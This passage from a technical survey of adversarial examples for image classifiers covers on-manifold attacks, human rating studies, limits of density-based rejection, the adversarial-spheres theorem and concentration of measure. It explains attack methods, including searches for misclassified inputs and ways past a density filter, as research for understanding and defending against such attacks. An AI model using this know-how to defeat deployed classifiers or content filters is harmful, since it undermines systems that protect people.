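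Training on generated adversarial examples also had mixed effects on clean accuracy, raising it from 74.7% to 78.1% on ImageNet but lowering it from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that this training improves generalization, unless many of the generated images were poor matches for real ones.

To avoid relying on a generator, the researchers also restricted pixel attacks to the directions in which images of a class vary most. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 12% of images under an attack confined to the 500 directions of greatest variation, and 22% under one confined to the 500 of least variation. This comparison is fairer because the perturbations in both attacks had the same length limit. Still, Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 class varies in about 20 directions, far fewer than 500, and a straight step along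 the 500 can easily leave a curved manifold.

Their theory explains why hardening misses on-manifold examples. They treat each class as a bell curve in many dimensions, wide in some directions and narrow in others. The wide directions represent the manifold. The model learns the centre of the curve and its variance λ in each direction, and its loss is the negative log density of the data. A step of length s from the centre raises the loss by s²/(2λ), so an attacker with a limited step length will choose the narrowest direction. If the data don't vary in some direction, λ is zero and any step that way makes the loss infinite. Steps along the manifold also raise the loss, but by less, so an attacker seeking the largest increase won't choose them.

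Adversarial training responds by widening the learned curve. In a direction with variance λ, it multiplies the learned variance by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is larger for weaker attacks. With L = 10, a direction of variance 1 becomes about 1.2 times as wide in variance, and a direction of variance 0.01 almost 14 times. Nearly all the hardening goes into directions that ordinary data hardly use.

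This fits the table well, but the loss in the theory measures how unlikely an input is, and an unlikely input isn't necessarily misclassified. So although the theory explains where adversarial training concentrates, we can't use it to determine how many classification errors lie along the manifold.

### Diffusion models and human judges

Diffusion models should make better on-manifold attacks than the autoencoders of 2018, since they generate far more realistic images. But the usual method lets the classifier's gradient steer the diffusion model towards a wrong label, and Collins and colleagues point out that this often produces a natural-looking image plus a tiny adversarial perturbation. The attacker has then used a compute-intensive generator to make an ordinary off-manifold example.

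Their own method steers the model towards images that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. It also averages the gradient over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens tiny perturbations. They made images to fool one network, a ResNet-50, and tested them on that network and eight others. On average, 68% of the images fooled a network, compared with 18% for a standard pixel attack. Errors that many different networks share are more likely to come from the content of the picture than from flaws specific to one network. But the steering uses a text prompt that names both classes, such as a burger and a banana, so some of the pictures may show both, which would make the "wrong" answer defensible.

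Only people can settle what a picture shows. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators voted on whether each adversarial image still showed the same item as the original. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports a larger study, which searched the codes of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, for pictures on which two hardened classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

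The four classifiers used in the search agreed with people about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree, a person can side with only one. A better measure comes from 17 other hardened classifiers that were not used in the search. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgments, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. These classifiers make mistakes on pictures that people can label, although people also disagreed about a fair number of the labels. The pictures did not always look natural, so a clear label doesn't show that a picture is on the manifold.

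*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested the other half of the definition by asking 346 people to rate real and adversarial photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Three of the six attacks used diffusion models, and one of these was designed to move along a manifold in the model's code space. None of the six produced images that passed as real. The manifold attack's images scored −1.16 on average, while the real photographs shown alongside them scored 0.72. The most convincing attack scored −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs, and it fooled the hardened target network only 8% of the time.

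Automatic measures gave very different results. One common measure compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. By this measure, the attack whose images people found most obviously fake came closest to real photographs. A researcher who uses such a measure to confirm that an attack stays on the manifold may be badly misled.

An on-manifold adversarial example therefore has to look real and show an object that people can name. The photographs most likely to meet both requirements are still unaltered ones that classifiers get wrong.

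### Why a density rule cannot refuse them all

Suppose a density rule has a false rejection rate of α. It can reject every error only if its rejection region contains the whole error set E. This is impossible if μ(E) is larger than α, since a region that holds 1% of ordinary inputs can't contain a set that holds 5% of them. At least a fraction μ(E) − α of ordinary inputs will then be both accepted and misclassified.

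The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues measured misclassifies 5.22% of unmodified photographs. With a false rejection rate of 1%, at least 4.22% of unmodified photographs will pass the filter and receive a wrong label, even if every rejected photograph is one the network would have misclassified. A better density model can't lower this bound, because it applies to any rule that rejects so few inputs.

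If μ(E) is smaller than α, the rule refuses enough inputs to cover every error, but it will catch all the errors only if they all lie among the inputs of lowest density. Training a classifier does not ensure this. If errors were independent of density, a rule that refuses 5% of ordinary inputs would catch 5% of the errors.

In practice, classifiers make more errors on rare inputs because training gave them fewer examples to learn from. Collins and colleagues describe a classifier that learned to recognise sharks partly by the sea around them and fails on a shark lying on sand, which is rare in photographs. To the extent that errors are of this kind, refusing rare inputs will lower the error rate, and that may be all the designer wants for a system that receives no adversarial inputs.

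Density-based rejection doesn't stop an attacker, who can choose which inputs to submit. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, and a density filter rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, including 90% of the errors. That would be a remarkably strong correlation between low density and error, and it would cut the share of ordinary inputs that are accepted and misclassified from 1% to 0.1%. But an attacker with copies of the classifier and the filter can try ordinary images one after another until one passes the filter with a wrong label. This takes about 100 images on average without the filter and about 1,000 with it, which is still a trivial amount of computing. A search through a generative model may well need fewer.

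An attacker who needs one particular mistake, such as getting a specific picture past a content filter, has a harder job, and the density rule may be a real obstacle. But an attacker who can use any accepted error can submit the same misclassified image repeatedly. The error rate on this attacker's accepted inputs is then 100%, however rare such errors are in ordinary use.

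## Two concentric spheres, a case that can be solved exactly

Nobody has a formula for the data manifold of photographs or the density on it, so an error that seems to lie on the manifold may lie slightly off it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by inventing a dataset whose manifold and density have exact formulas. They trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million random inputs, but still found errors on the manifold close to typical inputs. They also proved a limit on how far such errors can be from typical inputs, which depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions.

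### The dataset and the search for errors

The data lie only on the surfaces of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, the inner with radius 1 and the outer with radius 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, with both spheres equally likely, and its label is the sphere it lies on. To generate a point, a computer draws 500 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and rescales the list to a length of 1 or 1.3.

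A classifier can solve the task exactly by measuring the length of the input vector and answering "inner" if it is below 1.15. The classes don't overlap and the labels contain no noise, so every mistake comes from the classifier rather than the data.

The search for errors resembles an ordinary gradient attack, but it never leaves the sphere:

1. Start from a random point x on one of the spheres.
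2. Take a step of size 0.01 in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.
3. Rescale the result to the length of x, which puts it back on the same sphere.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first point that the classifier gets wrong.

The result has the same length as x, so it has the same true label and lies exactly on the manifold. This makes a decoder and human judges unnecessary. Finding the nearest error is computationally intractable in general, so the search may miss it, and the true distances can be shorter than the measured ones.

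Staying on the manifold restricts the attacker much less here than it does with photographs, because 499 of the 500 independent directions at any point on a sphere are tangent to the surface.

### A network with no measurable error

The first network had two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. It trained on 50 million distinct points. Gilmer and colleagues then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and observed no errors. Zero errors in 20 million samples gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million.

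The search still found errors on the manifold, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, because random directions in 500 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Even the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A typical point is therefore about seven times closer to an error than to any other point in a sample of this size.

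The researchers plotted the network's decision boundary on flat slices through the centre of the spheres. In a random slice, the boundary was almost exactly the circle halfway between the two classes. In a slice containing one of the worst errors, it bulged outwards so far that the network confidently labelled some points more than 2 units from the centre as "inner". In a slice through two such errors in perpendicular directions, the network mislabelled the whole outer circle. Random testing misses these regions because a random point has, on average, only 2/500 of its squared length in any given plane.

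The number of dimensions made a large difference. A network of the same design trained on 100 points in two dimensions made no errors on the manifold. The researchers also tried 10 to 100 dimensions in steps of 10. Below 100, the search eventually found no errors from any of its 100 starting points, though this doesn't prove that there were none. The mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and about 0.18 in 500.

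### An ellipsoid that is wrong in most directions

A ReLU network is too complicated for anyone to write down its error set, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied a network better suited to the task. This "quadratic network" has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. Its 500,002 parameters combine into a simple formula. If z₁ to z₅₀₀ are the coordinates of the input after a fixed rotation, the network computes

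α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

and answers "outer" if the result is positive. The boundary between the two answers is an ellipsoid, which is a sphere stretched or squeezed by a different amount along each axis.

The network makes no errors if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, and this depends on each coefficient separately. The inner sphere has a point on the first axis where z₁ is 1 and all other coordinates are 0, and the network labels it correctly only if α₁ is at most 1. At the outer sphere's point on the same axis, z₁ is 1.3, and the network is correct only if α₁ is at least 1/1.3², or about 0.592. The network therefore makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.592 and 1, and it makes errors on the manifold if even one lies outside that range.

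With a constant supply of new training points, the network learned all 500 coefficients correctly. With a fixed training set of 1 million points, it again made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

Wrong coefficients do so little harm because a random point mixes all 500 of them, and those that are too high offset those that are too low. To estimate the error rate on the inner sphere, write the random point as zᵢ = uᵢ/‖u‖, where the uᵢ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The network is wrong when the sum of αᵢzᵢ² exceeds 1, which is the same as

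(α₁ − 1)u₁² + … + (α₅₀₀ − 1)u₅₀₀² > 0.

A sum of so many independent terms roughly follows a bell curve. Its mean is m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and its variance is s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)², so

error rate ≈ Φ(m/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. This is the version derived in the paper's appendix. The formula in its main text has a sign error and omits a square root.

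Suppose that 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5. All 500 are wrong, but their average is 0.8, near the middle of the correct range. Here m is −100 and s is about 11.4, so the formula gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁸ on the inner sphere. The formula is crude this far from the mean, and an exact calculation gives less than 10⁻³³. The paper's estimates should also be read as rough.

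In the same example, an attacker can work out where the errors are. The network mislabels a point of the inner sphere when more than five sixths of its squared length lies in the 250 coordinates with coefficient 1.1. A typical point has half of its squared length there. Random testing would never find an error in this network, but an attacker can reach the nearest one by moving a typical point about 0.36 along the sphere. This distance is only slightly more than the gap between the spheres, and about a quarter of the usual distance between two random points on the inner sphere.

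A classifier can be very accurate while ignoring much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Jacobsen and colleagues built a simpler case in the original 500 dimensions, with a classifier that calculates the input's length from only the first 490 coordinates. It is nearly 100% accurate on random test data because the other ten coordinates usually hold only about 2% of the squared length.

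An attacker starting on the outer sphere can shift some of a point's length into those ten coordinates without leaving the sphere. If the cut-off is halfway between the typical lengths that the classifier measures for the two classes, a move of about 0.47 is enough to make it classify an outer point as an inner one. The reverse attack is impossible because the measured length of an inner point never exceeds 1, which is below the cut-off. All of this classifier's errors are therefore on the outer sphere.

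Training partly causes such mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with all its coefficients correct and then trained it. The average loss on test data kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall when the network becomes more confident about typical points, even if it starts to misclassify a few rare ones.

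### Why a tiny error set is close to everything

A theorem by Gilmer and colleagues shows that, on a high-dimensional sphere, even a better network cannot keep its errors far from most inputs without eliminating them. Here E contains only the errors on the inner sphere, μ(E) is the share of that sphere they occupy, and d(E) is the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest point of E. For a given μ(E), the theorem sets an upper limit on d(E).

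The proof begins by finding the shape that keeps errors as far away as possible. Imagine having to place a fixed amount of error somewhere on the sphere. If the errors are scattered, every point has some nearby, so it's better to put them all in one place. The best shape is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) states the underlying fact, known as an isoperimetric inequality: among all sets with the same share of the sphere, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance ε. The average distance can be written as

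d(E) = ∫ Pr[ distance from x to E > ε ] dε,

with ε running from 0 upwards. A cap makes the probability as large as possible for every ε, so it also gives the largest d(E).

The next step is to work out where a cap of a given share begins. Call the centre of the cap the north pole, and let x₁ be a point's height above the equator. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of 1/n. When n is large, a single coordinate nearly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/n. In 500 dimensions its standard deviation is about 0.045, so almost the whole surface lies close to the equator. A cap with share μ(E) therefore begins at a height of about

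h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves the same formula, with a relative error that vanishes as the dimension grows.

A typical point lies near the equator, so it has to travel a distance of about h to reach the cap. Since no other error set of the same size is farther away on average,

d(E) ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.

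In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins at a height of 0.98 and is a small patch around the pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface begins at about 0.10 and reaches almost to the equator, because so little of the surface lies above that height.

The paper's proof sketch multiplies the distance by √2. That factor is correct for the full path from the equator to the pole, which covers a height of 1 and a straight-line distance of √2. For the small heights that matter here, distance and height differ by less than 1%, and the paper's plot of the bound omits the factor. With or without it, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

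Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a related bound for sets that cover at least half of a sphere. The share of the sphere within a distance ε of such a set is at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For n = 500 and ε = 0.1, this is about 95%. Here ε is a distance along the surface, but the straight line between two points is never longer, so the bound also holds for straight-line distances.

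For n = 500, the formula of Gilmer and colleagues gives these values:

| Error rate μ(E) on the inner sphere | Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 6.71 | 0.30 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to 1 in 10 million, only slightly more than doubles the average distance. A classifier would need an error rate of about 1 in 100 billion for that distance to equal the gap between the spheres. At a given error rate, quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the distance.

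The theorem holds for any classifier, however it was trained, but it depends on the shape of the data. A sphere looks the same in every direction, whereas real images vary much more in some directions than in others. The paper also examined MNIST and found no equally tight bound there.

### Trained networks compared with the bound

A bound like this can be far from how real networks behave, so Gilmer and colleagues measured both quantities for 60 trained networks. They used the quadratic network, the small ReLU network, and a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They trained each design four times at each of five training set sizes: 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 and unlimited points. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from 1 million random points and the average distance from 100 searches.

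For all three designs, the measured distance was close to the maximum, so these networks were about as robust as any classifier with the same error rate can be on this dataset. Some appeared slightly better than the bound allows, which the researchers attribute to measurement noise and to searches that missed the nearest error.

This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, such as the ReLU network with a mean distance of 0.18, because a network that makes no mistakes on 1 million samples has no measurable error rate. If all of that ReLU network's errors formed one cap at that mean distance, the cap would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere, and a test on 10 million points would have hit it a few hundred times. The test found no errors, so the errors must be more spread out than a cap. At an error rate of 1 in 10 million, even the best possible arrangement of errors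 would increase the mean distance only to 0.23, an improvement of less than a third.

### What a density threshold does on the spheres

Because the data are uniform on each sphere, all points on the same sphere have the same density, whether the classifier gets them right or wrong. Even with a perfect density model, a density threshold can only accept or reject a whole sphere, so it cannot reject the errors on a sphere while accepting the correct points.

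The two spheres differ enormously from each other, however. Each holds half of the probability, but the outer one has a larger surface to spread it over. In 500 dimensions, surface area grows with the 499th power of the radius, so the density per unit area is higher on the inner sphere by a factor of

1.3⁴⁹⁹ ≈ 7 × 10⁵⁶.

The density is uniform only within each sphere, although the paper describes it as uniform over all the data. The ratio looks smaller when expressed in the usual unit, as 0.38 bits per dimension.

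With exact densities, a threshold has only three possible effects. A low threshold accepts both spheres, one between the two densities rejects the entire outer sphere, and a high one rejects everything. The false rejection rate can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a designer can't set it to 5%. The ranking procedure of Song and colleagues would give every outer point a p-value of about 0.5, because half of the training points have a density no higher than its own. Every inner point would get a p-value of 1. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, every point on either sphere would pass, including all those the classifier gets wrong.

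A trained density model would make small random errors, so its estimates would differ between points on the same sphere. A threshold set to refuse 5% of ordinary inputs would then refuse the tenth of the outer class with the lowest estimates. It would refuse none of the inner class, as long as the errors were small compared with the difference in density between the spheres. Which points it refused would be unrelated to which points the classifier gets wrong.

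An exact density model would still be useful against attacks that leave the manifold. The points of length greater than 2 that the ReLU network labelled "inner" have zero density, so any positive threshold rejects them. The filter fails only against errors on the spheres, but by the theorem, any classifier with a small error rate on the inner sphere has such errors close to most inputs there.

The rule also fails because it checks only whether the density is above a threshold. On this dataset, the density of a point identifies its sphere, so a system that compared the density with the classifier's answer could spot every error.

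### Whether adversarial examples carry an identifying mark

Gilmer and colleagues argue that adversarial examples on this dataset are not special as a class, and that no characteristic can reveal tampering. Their reason is that the isoperimetric argument also works in the other direction. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, a typical misclassified point has correctly classified points close by. Most errors, including those nobody constructed on purpose, are therefore adversarial examples for some ordinary input.

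A network can misclassify every point in a set that looks like ordinary data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on a similar pair of spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and the error rate on random test points fell as the training set grew. When they moved every training point 0.1 straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and gave it the label of its new sphere, the network misclassified all the moved points.

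The moved points are uniformly distributed on the two spheres, just like the original data. On their own, the errors are indistinguishable from a new sample of ordinary inputs, so a density model cannot detect them. A defender who has kept the training data can still recognise these errors, since each lies 0.1 from a training point and unrelated points are much farther apart. This wouldn't work against an attacker who starts from new random points, as in the search by Gilmer and colleagues.

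The conclusion is convincing for tests that measure only how typical an input is, but it doesn't cover tests that also use the classifier's answer. A point's distance from the origin determines its correct label, so comparing that label with the network's answer shows whether the network is wrong. In principle, a system could use this comparison to reject exactly the points in E, even though density doesn't distinguish them from correctly classified points.

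### Classifiers that solve the problem

The theorem relates the distance to errors to their frequency, so it doesn't constrain a classifier that makes none. The length rule is such a classifier, and the quadratic network learned an equally good one from unlimited training data. High dimension alone therefore doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable on this dataset, but it does make even a tiny error rate matter far more than its size suggests.

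The errors found by Nagarajan and Kolter also have a remedy. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) traced them to a small output bias, the constant that a network adds at the end of its calculation. In a ReLU network without any such constants, making an input 10% longer makes the output 10% larger but never changes its sign. The network therefore gives a point and its counterpart on the other sphere the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

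With an output bias, the sign of the network's output can change as a point is moved. Bachmann and colleagues proved that as the bias or the amount of training data increases, a simplified, infinitely wide network jumps from classifying none of the moved points correctly to classifying all of one class correctly, and then all of both. In their experiments with 100-dimensional spheres, the jumps came where the theory predicted. They conclude that the failure occurs because only length matters in this dataset, and that it does not carry over directly to other data.

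Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, solved the original problem with a method that isn't told to measure length. It uses only the distances between points. For radii of 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space, these distances are quite predictable:

| Pair of random points | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Both on the inner sphere | 1.41 |
| One on each sphere | 1.64 |
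| Both on the outer sphere | 1.84 |

The common nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point, fails with these numbers because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to training points on the inner sphere than to those on its own.

Garg and colleagues instead connect every two points that are less than about 1.49 apart. The inner training points then form one densely connected group, and each outer point has no connections. A new point is connected either to the whole group or to nothing. The method is called spectral because it turns this pattern into numbers using the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the connections. In the ideal case, all inner points receive one set of numbers and all outer points another, and any simple classifier can separate the two.

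A small change to the input doesn't affect the result, because it can't move a point across the threshold of 1.49. Garg and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method tolerates any change of length up to one eighth of the gap between the spheres, or 0.0375, for all but a tiny share of inputs, which shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues still applies, because the method can make errors, but the guaranteed distance is small enough for both results to hold.

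The proof needs more than 500 dimensions to work as described. In 500 dimensions, distances vary enough that about 0.7% of pairs on the inner sphere are more than 1.49 apart, so the group is not fully connected. A new inner point would still be connected to about 99% of the inner training points and an outer point to almost none, so the classes would be very easy to tell apart.

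## Whether the spheres result holds for real data

The spheres theorem depends on concentration of measure in the data. Image datasets don't seem to have enough of it to explain why networks are so easy to fool, because networks misclassify inputs much closer to real images than the geometry of the data requires. However, most of the evidence comes from attacks that can change an image in any way, so the errors they find may lie off the manifold. A density rule could in principle reject off-manifold errors, but not errors on the manifold.

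### Concentration of measure

About 1% of all possible sequences of 10,000 coin tosses contain 5,117 heads or more. Most sequences contain close to 5,000, so changing about 117 tosses from tails to heads is enough to move a typical sequence into that 1%, whereas two random sequences differ in about 5,000 places.

Much the same is true of any other set that holds 1% of the sequences. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand that applies whenever the n parts of an input are independent. If a set has probability p, the share of inputs that can reach it by changing at most b parts is at least

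1 − e^(−b²/n)/p.

If a set of sequences has a probability of 1%, at least 98.8% of all sequences can reach it by changing at most 300 of the 10,000 tosses. A distribution is concentrated if every set of modest probability is this close to almost every point. High-dimensional spheres have this property too, which is why even a small error set on a sphere is close to most inputs.

### Two theorems and two kinds of error

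Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody prove that any classifier with a modest error rate is vulnerable if its inputs come from a concentrated distribution. They count a changed input as an error only if the classifier's label differs from the true label of that changed input. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability. If μ(E) is larger than α(b₁), then

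- more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error, and
- at most a share α(b₂) of inputs lie farther than b₁ + b₂ from an error.

To prove the first claim, suppose that at least half of all inputs are farther than b₁ from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₁) of inputs lie within b₁ of that half. The error set is larger than α(b₁), so at least one error must lie within b₁ of an input in that half, which is a contradiction. The second claim follows from also applying the definition to the set of inputs within b₁ of an error.

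In many standard distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a cube and a bell curve equally wide in every direction, α shrinks so fast that the distances needed are proportional to 1/√n, as on the spheres. The paper leaves open whether images are concentrated.

If real data behaved like the spheres, density-based rejection would have a serious problem. The theorem applies to any set with enough probability, including the set of errors that lie on the data manifold. This set has the same probability as the set of all errors, because ordinary inputs always lie on the manifold. Almost every photograph would then have an on-manifold error nearby that a density check could miss.

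Shafahi and colleagues use a different definition of error. Their theorem concerns the cube of all possible images, with every colour value scaled to between 0 and 1. An image from class c has an adversarial example if the classifier gives a label other than c to some point of the cube within distance ε of the image, whether or not that point resembles real data.

The theorem makes two assumptions: the classifier assigns the label c to at most half of the cube, and the density of class c never exceeds some number U. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example with a probability of at least

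1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, which corrects a slip in the original exponent.

The result depends heavily on U. If the images of a class were random noise, spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and the formula would guarantee an error within a distance of 1 for at least 99.3% of them. A distance of 1 is very small here, since two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are typically about 23 apart.

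If the class uses only 90% of the range of each colour value, its density is at least (1/0.9)^3,072, or about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰. The formula then guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 10. A change of that length alters a typical colour value by about 46 of 255 levels, which anyone would notice.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that their theorem might not apply to a classifier with a "don't know" option, because such a classifier might assign labels to only a tiny part of the cube. An attacker could still push images into the region the classifier refuses to label. This matters if the attacker is tampering with other people's inputs, since a refusal then harms the person who sent the original.

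### How far from MNIST digits errors could be

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether their theorem could hold for MNIST by trying to place errors as far from the digits as possible. On a sphere, the best error set for this is a cap, the region beyond a flat cut, so they looked for a flat cut through the space of digit images. They chose the direction in which the training images vary most and placed the cut so that 1% of those images lay beyond it. They then measured the error rate and the average distance to the error set on the test images.

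The table compares this constructed set with the errors of two trained networks and with a cut in a direction of low variation. Distances are straight-line distances between images. An all-black image and an all-white one are 28 apart on this scale.

| Error set | μ(E) | d(E) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Hardened network | 1.4% | about 5.0 |
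| Cut in a direction of low variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The ordinary network makes fewer errors than the constructed set contains, yet its errors are five times closer to the data than that set is. The constructed set is a counterexample to any theorem that a 1% error rate on MNIST forces a classifier's errors to lie within an average distance of less than 6.59. Training can close much of the gap, as it did for the hardened network, though that network's true distance is probably somewhat smaller than 5.0 because attacks can miss the nearest error.

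None of these distances is measured along the manifold. Even a short step in a direction in which digits hardly vary leads to an image unlike any real digit, so an error set can be very close to the data in pixel space while containing few digits. The ordinary network's nearest errors may be such unrealistic images. Its errors on real digits, which make up the 0.7%, could be much farther than 1.3 from a typical image. A density rule could therefore help against the nearest errors even if it can't detect the rest.

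### Estimating concentration from images

The flat cut on MNIST was a single construction. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for estimating how concentrated a dataset is. They fix an error rate and a limit on the change to each pixel or colour value, then look for a set that contains a share of the images equal to the error rate and that as few other images as possible can reach within the limit. The share of images that are in the set or can reach it is the lowest possible error rate under attack for a classifier with that ordinary error rate.

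Nobody can search every possible set, so the researchers used a simple family of shapes. They grouped densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half spaces, where a half space is everything on one side of a flat cut. Half spaces are easy to work with because the points within a given distance of one form another half space.

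| Dataset and limit on each change | Boxes, 2019: in the set → in it or within reach | Flat cuts, 2021: in the set → in it or within reach |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

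Both methods search a limited family of sets, so apart from sampling error they can only overestimate the minimum. The lower figures from 2021 are therefore the better estimates. Prescott and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data from a 784-dimensional normal distribution, where the correct answer is 84.13%. Flat cuts gave 84.18%, while the box method did not find any set that left some of the data out of reach.

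The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues measured misclassifies 5.22% of unmodified photographs, and attacks succeed on all the others, so its robust accuracy is 0%. According to the 2021 estimate, the geometry of the data would allow a classifier with the same error rate for which attacks succeed on only about 1% more of the photographs.

Hardened networks do better but are still far from the limit. A well-known hardened CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary error rate of 12.70% had a reported error rate under attack of 52.96%. The box method found a set with a slightly higher ordinary error rate but an error rate under attack of only 29.21%. On MNIST, a hardened network with an error rate under attack of 10.70% is probably not close to the limit either, since the flat cuts give 1.75% for a similar ordinary error rate. The box method had given 8.28%, which made the network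 look close to the limit.

These results show that good error sets exist, but not that anyone can train a classifier to have them. Building such a classifier would require knowing the true label of every image outside the chosen set. Some other obstacle, such as too little training data or the design of networks, may prevent training from producing one.

The estimates are also relevant to hidden errors. They allow the changed image to leave the manifold, and requiring it to stay there can't increase the number of images from which an attacker could reach the set. So at these limits, the geometry of CIFAR-10 doesn't force a classifier to have on-manifold errors near most photographs. However, the estimates don't cover the larger pixel changes that moving along the manifold often takes, such as those from tilting a letter.

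### Robust classifiers need data that fill little space

If concentration of measure makes robustness impossible, it is natural to ask what kind of data makes it possible. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that the data must put most of their probability into a very small volume. Suppose that a classifier gives the correct label under every change of length ε or less, for all but a share δ of inputs. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set with a volume of at most

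C · e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label.

An input can withstand every change of size up to ε only if it lies at least ε inside the border of its class's region. Removing a layer of thickness ε from the border of a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. For a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, removing a layer 0.01 thick leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion. If most images of the class are to withstand these changes, they must fit into the volume that remains.

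Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because it means nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term "localized".

Localized data are necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small volume. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. A robust classifier exists if each class has nearly all of its probability in its own set and little within 2ε of the other classes' sets. In the simplest case, this classifier assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set. Its output elsewhere does not affect its robustness, so a system could reject all other inputs.

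They illustrate this with a sphere on which one class occupies a small cap and the other covers the rest. The first class's density rises without limit towards the cap's centre, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless. A hyperplane through the edge of the cap is a robust classifier.

Pal and colleagues take human vision as evidence that natural images are localized, because people are hard to fool with small changes to an image. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and it doesn't show how to find a robust classifier.

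### Higher resolution and easier attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization directly on three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten image generators. They drew the smallest box around the images of each class, with its sides along the main directions of variation, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

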